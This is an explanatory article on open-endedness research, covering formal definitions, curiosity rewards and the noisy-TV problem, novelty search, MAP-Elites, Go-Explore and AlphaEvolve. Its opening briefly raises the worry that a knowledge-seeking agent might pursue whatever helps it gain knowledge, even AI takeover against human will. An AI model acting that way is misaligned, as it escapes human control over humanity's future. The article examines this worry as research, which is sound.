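# Open-endedness research and AI systems built to seek knowledge: how they work and whether they raise the risk of AI takeover

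## What open-endedness means, and how it differs from curiosity

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new and comprehensible things with no built-in endpoint. The standard example is biological evolution, and another is human science and technology. Open-endedness research tries to reproduce this capacity in software. The field grew out of computer simulations of life and was tiny for decades, but machine-learning researchers have since taken it up. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 200 machine-learning papers used the term in 2022.

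Much of the interest comes from the hope that such systems could do research. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, claims that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. The same prospect worries people who study AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human will. An agent that wants knowledge without limit might also want whatever helps it get knowledge. Judging that worry requires distinguishing a process that never stops producing novelty from an agent that is curious.

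### Search with and without an objective

Most machine learning works by searching for solutions that best meet a fixed objective. An engineer defines a score, and a program makes small changes to a candidate solution, keeps the changes that raise the score, and stops when the score no longer improves. An evolutionary algorithm does this with a whole population, breeding from the best candidates and discarding the rest. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, compare this with the evolution of life, which they describe as a single run of a single algorithm that invented all of nature. Most evolutionary algorithms, by contrast, converge on a solution or get stuck within a few days, and even those built for variety run out of new things fairly soon.

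Stanley and his co-authors put much of the blame on the objective. Suppose a program breeds simulated creatures for speed, and a mutation produces a precursor of wings that doesn't make the creature faster. The program discards it, along with everything wings might have led to. Researchers call such a precursor a stepping stone, meaning an intermediate result that leads to a later success although it did not look like progress. Stanley and Lehman's alternative, novelty search, drops the score and breeds from whichever candidates behave least like their predecessors. Starting from two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced robots that walked, on average, significantly better than those from a search that bred for walking. This shows that search without an objective need not be random, because working out how a candidate's behaviour differs from everything before it takes real information.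 But the result comes from one simulator, and it hardly makes objectives useless.

Sigaud and colleagues trace the term "open-endedness", as applied to intelligent machines, to a 1969 text by Reader. He argued that there is no end to the range of tasks a human intellect can master, so a machine could keep impersonating a human only if it also never stopped learning. The term was later taken up in artificial life, the field that builds simulated worlds with evolving creatures in them. In a world called Tierra, the creatures were computer programs competing for processor time; in Polyworld, they foraged and fought on a flat plane. Researchers hoped for an explosion of complexity, but their populations mostly settled down. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics", measurements meant to detect open-endedness, and a world called Geb eventually passed the test at the highest grade. Yet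 as Stanley and colleagues admit, anyone watching these worlds saw creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, and not much else. Researchers were still not convinced by the test result, so they turned to arguing about what "open-endedness" should mean.

Three machine learning terms come up often in that argument. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, strengthening behaviour that leads to a higher numerical reward. A foundation model is a large neural network that learns general patterns from a huge body of text, images or other data and can be used for many purposes. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example.

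### A definition in terms of an observer

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system will produce, without reference to evolution or goals. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be anything the observer can examine, such as a design, a behaviour, a program or a paper. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer uses a statistical model of the system to predict a later artifact, number T, and a loss measures how wrong the prediction is. Because the artifacts may involve chance, the definition uses the expected loss, L(t, T), which is the average over many identical copies of the system.

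The system shows novelty if, for every t and every T > t, there is a still later T′ > T such that

> L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and somewhere further ahead lies an artifact that the frozen model predicts less well. The system is learnable if, for every T and every pair t < t′ < T,

> L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

A system is learnable if seeing more of its past makes the same future artifact easier for an observer to predict. It is open-ended for that observer if and only if it is both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues credit the informal version of this definition to Lisa Soros, who spoke of being "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

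For example, if a system has L(t, T) = T − t, an observer who has seen two artifacts has a loss of 3 on the fifth and 7 on the ninth. The loss keeps rising for later artifacts, so novelty holds. After the observer has seen two more artifacts, the loss on the fifth falls from 3 to 1, so learnability holds too. Other loss functions fail one or both conditions.

| Expected loss | t = 2, T = 5 | t = 2, T = 9 | t = 4, T = 5 | Novel? | Learnable? |
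|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T − t | 3 | 7 | 1 | yes | yes |
| T | 5 | 9 | 5 | yes | no |
| 1 + 1/t | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | no | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | no | no |

A constant loss fails novelty because nothing further ahead is harder to predict than what comes next. It also fails learnability, since both inequalities are strict. Any loss that does not depend on t fails learnability because the observer's experience does not reduce it.

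The novelty condition is weaker than it looks, since it sets no minimum rate at which surprise must grow. The function L(t, T) = 1 − t/T satisfies both conditions, yet for an observer at t = 2 it rises only from 0.9 at T = 20 to 0.99 at T = 200 and never reaches 1. A system could therefore meet the condition even if its increases in surprise shrink towards zero. The learnability condition, by contrast, fails if a single artifact briefly leaves the observer more confused. Hughes and colleagues concede that this is rather strict and suggest a looser version in which a longer history only rarely increases the loss.

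Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. The paper gives the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find each design novel but cannot learn the principles behind it. An alien with vast knowledge of flight understands the designs but finds nothing new in them. The system is open-ended only for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs novel and can learn from them.

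The loss reflects what the observer finds interesting. A research student following another laboratory's papers will probably ignore the typeface and attend to the method, so errors in predicting typefaces do not count. This is a reasonable way to handle "interesting", a word that earlier writers left vague, but it mostly moves the difficulty to choosing the right loss, which the definition leaves open. A laboratory that kept repeating one result could in principle qualify as open-ended under a loss that measured typography. The one restriction is that the observer must fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the artifacts and score a sequence of their own invention.

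Observers also forget. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will find them novel and learnable until their memory fills up. If they have forgotten what a derivative is by the time they reach the chain rule, the earlier articles will be little help. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon, such as AdA, a game-playing agent whose novelty levels off after about a month of training.

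### Four test cases

On a television showing random static, each pixel is an independent coin toss. An observer soon learns that every pixel is lit half the time, and then has nothing more to learn. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the static fails the novelty test, although it stays surprising in the everyday sense because nobody can predict the next frame. Novelty requires L to rise, but noise only adds a constant to it, so the expected loss is the same for the next frame as for the millionth. The third row of the table, 1 + 1/t, has this shape.

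If the television also has a remote control that occasionally switches it to an arbitrary new random pattern, each change of channel may bring novelty. But the channels already seen carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not help to predict it, and this time the system fails on learnability.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the best human Go players, is the paper's leading example of an open-ended system. Its artifacts are the successive policies, or strategies, it learns by playing against itself. Expert players find these policies novel because they include winning moves that professionals would rarely choose. Experts can also learn from the policies and improve their results against the program, but further training then produces new policies that beat the people who studied the earlier ones. AlphaGo can be open-ended only over a finite time horizon,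 because Go has finitely many positions and cannot keep producing greater surprises forever. The classification also depends on the observer being an expert, because an oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new, and an average club player would eventually be unable to learn from the policies.

Open-endedness also doesn't guarantee that a system explores its whole domain. A system can keep surprising experts and still have large gaps in what it knows. For example, researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and are simple enough for amateurs to use.

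Hughes and colleagues give a foundation model trained once on a fixed dataset as an example of a system that is not open-ended. If the model could learn the distribution of its data, so could a sufficiently capable observer, who would eventually find the model's output no more novel than static. This argument seems right as far as it goes, but no human could model the whole training set, so the model may look open-ended to a person for a long time. Hughes and colleagues also describe two ways around this limit. Developers retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions with people and the world. And because a model's output depends on the text it receives, a program could repeatedly feed it earlier results and check the new ones against some outside measure of validity. The argument therefore applies only to the frozen model on its own and does not settle whether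 a research system built around one is open-ended.

### What earlier definitions asked for

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, came at the problem from the side of the machinery. They took open-endedness to be the continual production of novelty and asked what an evolving world needs in order to achieve it. They proposed four necessary conditions:

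1. Individuals must meet some nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion, as trees made giraffes possible.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the system represents an individual should cap its size or complexity.

The lack of a fitness score is deliberate. Soros and Stanley point out that novelty is much harder to formalise than improvement, and that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to others. Ranking individuals therefore risks closing off promising paths.

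To test the idea, Soros and Stanley built a world called Chromaria. Each creature sets out from the centre to look for a spot whose colours match its own, and gets one attempt to plant itself there. If the colours match, the creature may reproduce, and it adds its own colours to the landscape. This creates places for later creatures that would otherwise have had nowhere to settle. Chromaria stagnated when they withheld one of the four conditions. One controlled experiment in one world is weak evidence for a claim about all possible worlds, and Soros and Stanley present the list as a hypothesis and leave open whether the four conditions together would be enough.

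Sigaud and colleagues defined open-endedness relative to an observer a year before Hughes's group did. They call a process open-ended for a given observer if, after any point in time, it will still generate something new from that observer's perspective. It follows that the process must generate infinitely many distinct things. They acknowledge that this is a weak requirement. A naive observer would count a process that sets the goals "count to 1", "count to 2", "count to 3" and so on as open-ended, and also one that asks a robot to travel at speeds ever closer to its maximum. To make the definition stricter, they propose requiring either a more demanding observer or a process that invents new kinds of goal as well as new goals of the same kind.

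Hughes's definition handles counting more neatly. An observer who has grasped the rule predicts every later number exactly, so the loss stays at zero and counting fails the novelty requirement. The definition also excludes static, which an observer who treated every frame as new would have to accept under the earlier definition. The robot edging towards its top speed is harder to exclude, since the function 1 − t/T behaves in much the same way and passes. Both definitions also apply over an endless future, so no finite period of observation can confirm that a system meets them. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that one would have to wait for ever to be certain that an agent qualifies.

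### Curiosity as a reward

None of these definitions requires a curious agent. Researchers introduced curiosity to machine learning separately, to help agents learn when rewards are scarce. An agent in a maze may receive no reward until it finds the exit, and it learns very little by wandering at random until then. Designers therefore add an intrinsic reward for surprise or learning, which the agent computes for itself. This reward doesn't depend on success at an outside task. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward at step t as r = rᵉ + β·rⁱ, where rᵉ comes from the environment, rⁱ comes from the agent, and β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. If rᵉ is zero, the agent's only reward is the intrinsic one.

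The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two versions of the intrinsic reward in 1991. Both need a world model, the part of the agent that learns to predict the results of its actions. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) presents the two versions side by side. Let e(θ) be the error that a world model θ makes on the step the agent has just taken, and let θₜ and θₜ₊₁ be the model before and after it trains on that step.

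- Prediction error: rⁱ = e(θₜ)
- Learning progress: rⁱ = e(θₜ) − e(θₜ₊₁)

Suppose the agent tries an unfamiliar door, and its prediction error is 8 before training on the experience and 5 after. The prediction-error reward is 8, and the learning-progress reward is 3, the amount the error fell. If the agent then looks at static, its error is 7 both before and after training, so the prediction-error reward is 7 every time and the learning-progress reward is zero. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that problems with random environments appeared soon after prediction-error rewards were introduced, and that the first proposed solution was to reward errors that shrink over time.

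Prediction error still works well as a reward in many environments. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on it alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, without showing them the score or telling them when a game had ended. The agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated the longer the agent plays, which makes it harder to predict and so earns more reward. Losing returns the agent to an opening screen it can already predict, so it learned to stay alive even though nobody rewarded survival. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity works partly because people design games to lead players from one new thing to the next, so seeking novelty tends to raise the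 score.

They also identified where the method should fail. If what happens next is truly random, even a perfect world model keeps making errors, and the agent will seek out whatever is most random. This effect did not appear in their games, so they tested for it by putting the television from the thought experiment in a three-dimensional maze. The maze had nine rooms, with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. Without the television, agents given only this outside reward never found it, while agents with curiosity added typically learned to reach it every time. When the experimenters added the television and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically. Some agents still came to reach the goal reliably after a long enough run, so writers slightly overstate the result when they call the television a trap, as they often do. However,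 these agents also had the outside reward, which an agent driven by curiosity alone would lack.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains the failure as a bad proxy. Prediction error is supposed to stand in for the value of the information that the agent would gain. Watching the television yields no useful information, but the error is higher there than anywhere else and never falls, so an agent that maximises its reward watches television. A reward for prediction error depends on how high the loss is, whereas the formal definition of open-endedness depends on how the loss changes. Novelty requires the loss to rise as one looks further ahead, and learnability requires it to fall with experience, but the loss on static does neither for long.

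How much the distraction hurts performance depends on the setting. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of its time in the noisy room of a four-room maze as an agent that had no such bonus and trained towards a goal. Its success rate dropped by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent, so the large difference in time spent in the noisy room made only a small difference to success.

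Bhaskara and Wang ran a cleaner test, with no outside goal. Their world is a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half displays its own fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, which a model can learn, and each cell in the other half displays fresh noise at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the error of each agent's world model on the learnable half, averaged over five runs. The prediction-error agent finished at 7.11. A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would score about 7.07, so this agent had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. The learning-progress agent did far better, at 2.94, but agents that moved at random did better still, at 2.35.

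That last comparison counts against the standard cure. Bhaskara and Wang say this happens because Schmidhuber's one-step version estimates how noisy a place is from a single observation, using a world model that has barely begun to learn. They also note that random movement does well on an open grid without obstacles. Their own method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain in each place after learning, and rewards only error above that estimate. It reached 1.86, close to the 1.74 of a version that was given the true noise level.

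Hou and colleagues use a related correction, comparing the current error with a learned estimate of the error before the last update. In a simulated driving task, adding an action that replaces the agent's observation with noise reduced their agent's coverage of the possible states from 76.5% to 67.0%, and a prediction-error agent's coverage from 90.9% to 12.8%. Without the noise, four of the six rival methods covered more states than theirs. Rewarding real learning is the right goal, but learning is hard to measure while the agent is still learning, and Hou and colleagues describe reliable exploration around noise as an open problem.

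### An open-ended process and a curious agent

Hughes and colleagues call their novelty condition effectively a generalisation of curiosity, and the mathematics supports this, since both start from the errors of a predictive model. The difference is that a curious agent is rewarded for its surprise, which shapes what it does next, while the observer in the definition of open-endedness is outside the system and its surprise changes nothing there. A designer can connect the two by building a stand-in for the observer, which Hughes and colleagues call a proxy observer, into the system and using its judgements to steer the search, but the definition does not require this.

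So a process can be open-ended even if nothing in it seeks knowledge. Evolution filled the planet with new forms through organisms that only reproduced or failed to. The creatures of Chromaria look for matching colours, and AlphaGo trains to win at Go. Any novelty is in the sequence these systems produce, as judged by an observer trying to follow it.

An agent can also want knowledge inside a process that is not open-ended. A perfect learner on Bhaskara and Wang's grid will study the 450 fixed patterns until it has mastered them, and then neither the agent nor anyone watching it will have anything left to discover. The agent in front of the static collects its reward indefinitely without achieving anything new. Giving agents more independence does not guarantee open-endedness. Sigaud and colleagues observe that an agent that sets its own goals may keep drawing them from the same limited set,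 while an endless supply of new goals can come from the environment or from other agents.

Even an intrinsic reward is only a signal that shapes an agent during training. The trained agent may or may not have knowledge as a final goal, something it wants for its own sake, and showing that the process around it is open-ended does not establish that it does.

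## Quality-diversity search and Go-Explore: keeping an archive of stepping stones

Novelty search grew into a family of algorithms built around an archive, a stored collection of past solutions or states from which the search continues. The archive keeps odd results available as possible stepping stones, even if nobody can yet tell what they will lead to. These algorithms have overcome long-standing challenges in video games and robotics, and some now run inside systems that write programs and improve on known mathematical results. People still make several choices that shape what the algorithms find, although designers often, and fairly, describe the search itself as an alternative to chasing objectives.

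### Why chasing an objective can fail

Some objectives are deceptive, meaning that following them leads a search into a dead end. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens as the wearer pulls their fingers apart. To get out, the wearer has to push their fingers together first, which looks like a step backwards.

To test the idea, they evolved simulated robots to find their way through a maze. Each robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that show the rough direction of the goal, and a small neural network turns these readings into steering and speed. The evolutionary algorithm starts with very simple networks and adds connections over the generations. In the ordinary version, a robot's fitness is f = b − d, where d is its straight-line distance from the goal when time runs out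 and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. The mazes contain dead ends that run towards the goal, so a robot stuck in one scores well. In the harder maze, the route to the goal first passes through areas where fitness is much lower.

The other version uses the same algorithm with the same settings, but replaces fitness with a novelty score. For a robot x, the score is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

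> ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k robots in the current population and the archive whose behaviour is most similar to that of x. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley defined behaviour as where the robot finishes, and dist as the squared distance between two such places. Suppose k is 3. A robot that finishes in a crowded dead end, with its nearest neighbours 1, 2 and 3 units away, scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. A robot that finishes in an empty corridor, with its nearest neighbours 10, 11 and 12 units away, scores (100 + 121 + 144)/3, or about 121.7. The program breeds from the second robot even if it is further from the goal. Any robot whose score passes a threshold also enters the archive permanently, which makes the search less likely to drift back to places it has already covered.

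As a control, Lehman and Stanley ran the algorithm with parents picked at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting closer to the goal worked no better than picking parents at random. In the medium maze, both this method and novelty search always succeeded, but rewarding closeness took about three times as many trials (56,334 on average, against 18,274 for novelty search).

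Lehman and Stanley designed these mazes to be deceptive, so the result of 39 against 3 is little evidence of how often real problems are deceptive. The bottom row shows a more basic limit. Once a robot could leave the maze, it could always finish somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, so novelty search could find new behaviours without breeding robots that could handle corridors. The walls had kept the number of possible behaviours small, much as physics limits the ways the two-legged robots described earlier can fall (those robots averaged 4.04 metres in 15 seconds with novelty search, against 2.88 with fitness). Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better than search with an objective. Novelty search puts no pressure on a solution to improve once it has been found, and they suggest using an objective to polish the results.

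### MAP-Elites: the best of every kind

Quality-diversity search combines the two pressures. It looks for many different solutions, each as good as possible of its kind. The difficulty is that a single contest on quality tends to wipe out diversity. Lehman and Stanley, whose argument Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, retell, likened such a contest to making butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers on speed. Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, lets a solution compete only with others of the same kind. It works as follows:

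1. The user chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few behaviour descriptors, which are measurable features such as its height and weight.
2. The program divides the range of each descriptor into intervals. This produces a grid of cells, or niches.
3. It generates some random designs, measures them and puts each in the cell that matches its descriptors. If two land in the same cell, it keeps the better one.
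4. It picks a filled cell at random, makes a copy of the design there with random changes (a mutation), and measures the copy's performance and descriptors.
5. If the copy belongs in an empty cell, it goes in. If the cell already has an occupant, the copy replaces it only by performing better. The program then returns to step 4.

A mutated copy often belongs in a different cell from its parent. A grid with four cells and invented speeds shows why this matters. The last column gives the QD-score, a common summary of such an archive. *GAE* (2026), a paper on evolving programs, defines it as the sum of performance over all filled cells.

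| Round | Parent | Copy | Short, light | Short, heavy | Tall, light | Tall, heavy | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 4 | 2 | empty | empty | 6 |
| 1 | short, light | tall, light, speed 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | empty | 7 |
| 2 | short, heavy | short, light, speed 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | empty | 7 |
| 3 | tall, light | tall, heavy, speed 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | tall, heavy | short, heavy, speed 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 16 |

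In round 2 the program throws the copy away, because a speed of 3 does not beat the 4 already in that cell. In round 4 the copy replaces a slower robot. The tall, light robot from round 1 is the slowest of all, with a speed of 1, and a search that kept only the fastest design would have discarded it at once. This program kept it because it had a cell to itself, and two rounds later it became the parent of the fastest robot on the grid.

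Mouret and Clune looked for this pattern in real runs. They evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina", and sorted them by total connection cost and by how far they divided into separate modules. Most of the best networks had parents in nearby cells. But when the researchers traced the full ancestry of four of them, chosen at random, the lines of descent passed through many distant regions of the grid. Four is a small sample, though Mouret and Clune say a more thorough study in another domain found the same thing. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites also found better single networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm designed only for that purpose. Mouret and Clune attribute this to deception in the retina task. They also called their data preliminary and said they would redo every experiment.

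A full grid also provides alternatives for when the best solution stops working. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built one for a six-legged robot. They measured performance by walking speed and used six descriptors, the proportions of time that each leg spent on the ground. With five possible values per leg, the grid has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The program simulated millions of gaits and filled about 13,000 cells, each with the fastest gait it had found of that type.

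The team then damaged the real robot, for instance by removing a leg. The robot tries the gait rated highest in the archive, without first diagnosing the fault. It measures its actual speed and adjusts its predictions for that gait and similar ones. It repeats this until a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any other. Across four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds. With one leg missing, it walked at 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait. A robot arm with broken joints recovered from 14 kinds of damage in under two minutes each time.

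This speed seems to come from the archive. Each gait has 36 adjustable numbers, and when Cully and colleagues used a standard learning method to search those numbers directly, without the grid, it found no working gait. Most of the 13,000 gaits would have been useless to a designer who only wanted an undamaged robot to walk fast.

### Go-Explore: remember, return, explore

Go-Explore keeps an archive of places an agent has reached, instead of the designs that MAP-Elites stores. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (*Go-Explore*, 2019) developed it for two Atari games on which reinforcement learning had done poorly. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. In Pitfall, 32 rewards are scattered over 255 rooms and many actions lose a few points, so agents learned to stand still. Adding an intrinsic reward for novelty or surprise had helped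 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best such agents averaged about 11,500 points. No agent had scored above zero in Pitfall under the usual test conditions.

Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that curiosity rewards have two faults. They call the first one detachment. Intrinsic reward runs out because a place stops being new after enough visits. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, then happens to wander into the eastern one and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the western maze still holds plenty of reward, but the path there is no longer new. No reward leads the agent back, and it has probably forgotten the way by then.

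Derailment happens when the agent is still drawn to a promising place but can't get there. Reinforcement learning agents explore by taking some random actions in place of the ones they have learned, even on the way to places they already know. If 1% of actions are random and any random action ruins the attempt, an agent will complete a 100-step path about 37% of the time and a 300-step path about 5% of the time. It therefore reaches the most distant places least often, although exploring from them would be most useful.

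Go-Explore separates returning from exploring. It treats similar game states as one cell. In the simplest version, it shrinks the screen image to 11 by 8 grey pixels, and any two moments that look the same at that resolution count as the same cell. The archive begins with the starting position alone, and the program then repeats a loop:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for those it has rarely visited or that have recently led to new ones.
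2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way, either by loading a saved copy of the game or by replaying the actions that led there.
3. Take 100 random actions.
4. Add every new cell to the archive, together with the path to it. If the program has found a better path to an old cell, one with a higher score or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old path.

None of this uses a neural network. The random actions work because they start at the edge of explored territory. The replacement rule comes from MAP-Elites, and Ecoffet and colleagues describe Go-Explore as an enhanced quality-diversity algorithm.

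The loop produces a list of button presses that wins in a game where nothing ever varies, but a delay of a fraction of a second would make it fail. A later phase, which Ecoffet and colleagues call robustification, therefore trains a neural network to play well under disturbance. The network starts near the end of a successful path, with random delays and sticking buttons added to the game. Each time it can match the original score, training moves the starting point back a little, until the network can play from the beginning. The network has to match the path's score but doesn't have to copy its moves, and it often scores higher. Learning from a single path worked in 40% of attempts, while learning from ten paths worked in all five attempts.

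The most direct evidence for the diagnosis comes from a simulated robot arm in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021). The arm earned a reward only when it put an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore found ways to put the object on each of the four shelves. An agent with a curiosity reward, using the same division into cells, had earned no reward for the task after a billion frames of training, about 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. The curiosity agent never learned to grasp the object reliably, as one would expect if random actions kept spoiling the grip.

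The average scores in the two games are below. "Game knowledge" means the designers defined cells by facts such as the room number, the character's position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys held.

| Version | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| 2019, shrunken images | 43,763 | no reward found |
| 2019, game knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
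| 2021, shrunken images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2021, game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2021, game knowledge, no saved games | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The score of 1.7 million points in Montezuma's Revenge beats the human world record of 1.2 million, and the maximum score in Pitfall is 112,000. However, "average human" is a low standard. The 2019 paper reports a human expert score of 34,900 in Montezuma's Revenge, and the version without game knowledge beats that by only about a quarter.

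### The objection about resetting the game

When Ecoffet's team first announced these results, other researchers questioned whether loading saved games was legitimate. A physical robot can't jump back to where it was ten minutes ago. Most rival agents had also trained with random disturbances throughout, while Go-Explore trained with them only in its second phase, so the comparison was somewhat uneven.

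If an episode has T steps and the path back to the chosen cell takes ℓ steps, replaying that path leaves only T − ℓ steps for exploration, whereas loading a saved state leaves all T. This calculation comes from *TopoExplore* (2026), which describes a recent variant of Go-Explore. Ecoffet and colleagues reported that loading cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten.

Their first answer was that the objection confuses two kinds of problem. Sometimes an agent has to learn in the real world. More often, they argued, engineers train it in a simulator and care only whether the finished policy is reliable, so they should be free to use everything the simulator allows. They restricted their 2019 claims to this second kind of problem. They also admitted that exploiting the simulator can fail, and gave the example of an agent that has to cross a busy road. If the simulated traffic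 is identical every time, the search will find a lucky dash between the cars and prefer it to the longer route over a bridge, and later training cannot make the dash safe.

Ecoffet and colleagues' second answer was to build a version without saved games. They trained a network to travel to whichever cell the program selects, with disturbances present from the start. Its scores, in the bottom row of the table, are far above the previous best in both games, so the method can work without resetting the game.

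The reply is incomplete, because the team tested this version only with game knowledge, and it scored much lower than the version that could load saved games. Its scores were still rising when training stopped, however.

### Language models inside the loop

Classic Go-Explore needs a designer to specify which states count as new and which are worth returning to. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) hands these decisions to a foundation model. At each turn, GPT-4 picks the most promising state from a list of those archived, chooses the actions to try from there, and judges whether each new state is interesting enough to keep.

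They tested it on three kinds of task: an arithmetic puzzle (combine four numbers to make 24), a grid world in which the agent follows written instructions, and text adventures. On one representative task of each kind, it succeeded in 100%, 84% and 92% of runs, compared with 38%, 4% and 0% for classic Go-Explore. But classic Go-Explore normally takes millions of steps or more, and it had only 250 in the grid world, so the result mainly shows how much trial and error a model's general knowledge can save.

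Lu and colleagues also replaced each of the model's decisions in turn. With random actions, success fell to 68%, 24% and 0%. With a random choice of state to return to, it fell to 96%, 48% and 76%. With an archive that kept everything, it fell to 93%, 64% and 64%. Choosing sensible actions therefore mattered most on these tasks. Judging what is interesting also helped, but the grid-world and text-game figures each come from only 25 runs, and their margins of error reach 20 percentage points.

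AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores the new versions. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system keeps the archive varied with methods such as MAP-Elites or "islands", groups of programs that evolve separately. The main change from the 2015 algorithm is that a language model makes the mutations. It can propose edits that make sense, whereas a random change usually breaks a program.

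The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing time in science and machine learning. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. For 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice. These results don't show how much the archive contributed and how much the language model did. *RankEvolve* (2026), which uses a similar system to improve search engines, gives the usual argument for the archive, which is that the search would soon stall if it always rewrote the best program.

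Open versions of AlphaEvolve followed quickly. One, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) adds a stage that searches the scientific literature.

### How far the search is free of human goals

In all of these systems, people decide what counts as different. OpenEvolve, another open version of AlphaEvolve, sorts programs by features that the user defines (*Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, 2025). RankEvolve uses a program's length and how much its text differs from the others. *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (2026), which searches for codes that protect quantum computers from errors, uses the proportion of a code's qubits that carry useful information, a feature it would probably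 take a specialist to think of.

The choice of behaviour descriptors sometimes matters less than one would expect. Cully and colleagues replaced their six leg measurements with six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63, and the robot recovered from damage about as well. Lehman and Stanley recorded each maze robot's position 200 times along its route instead of once at the end, which gave the search a far larger space of behaviours, and saw no significant loss of performance.

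When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, down from 39. Robots at the same distance on opposite sides of the goal now counted as identical, which hid the stepping stones. They advise ignoring differences that have no bearing on the objective and keeping those that might lead to it. A designer needs an objective in mind to follow that advice. In the 2021 Go-Explore results, using game knowledge to define the cells multiplied scores by about 40 in Montezuma's Revenge and about 15 in Pitfall.

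The performance measure gives people more control over the outcome. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, divides a simulated football pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, and fills each with the situation in which a trained team falls furthest short of what another policy could achieve. The archive is the same kind as before, but this measure makes it collect weaknesses. Choosing the measure can be most of the work of using AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions.

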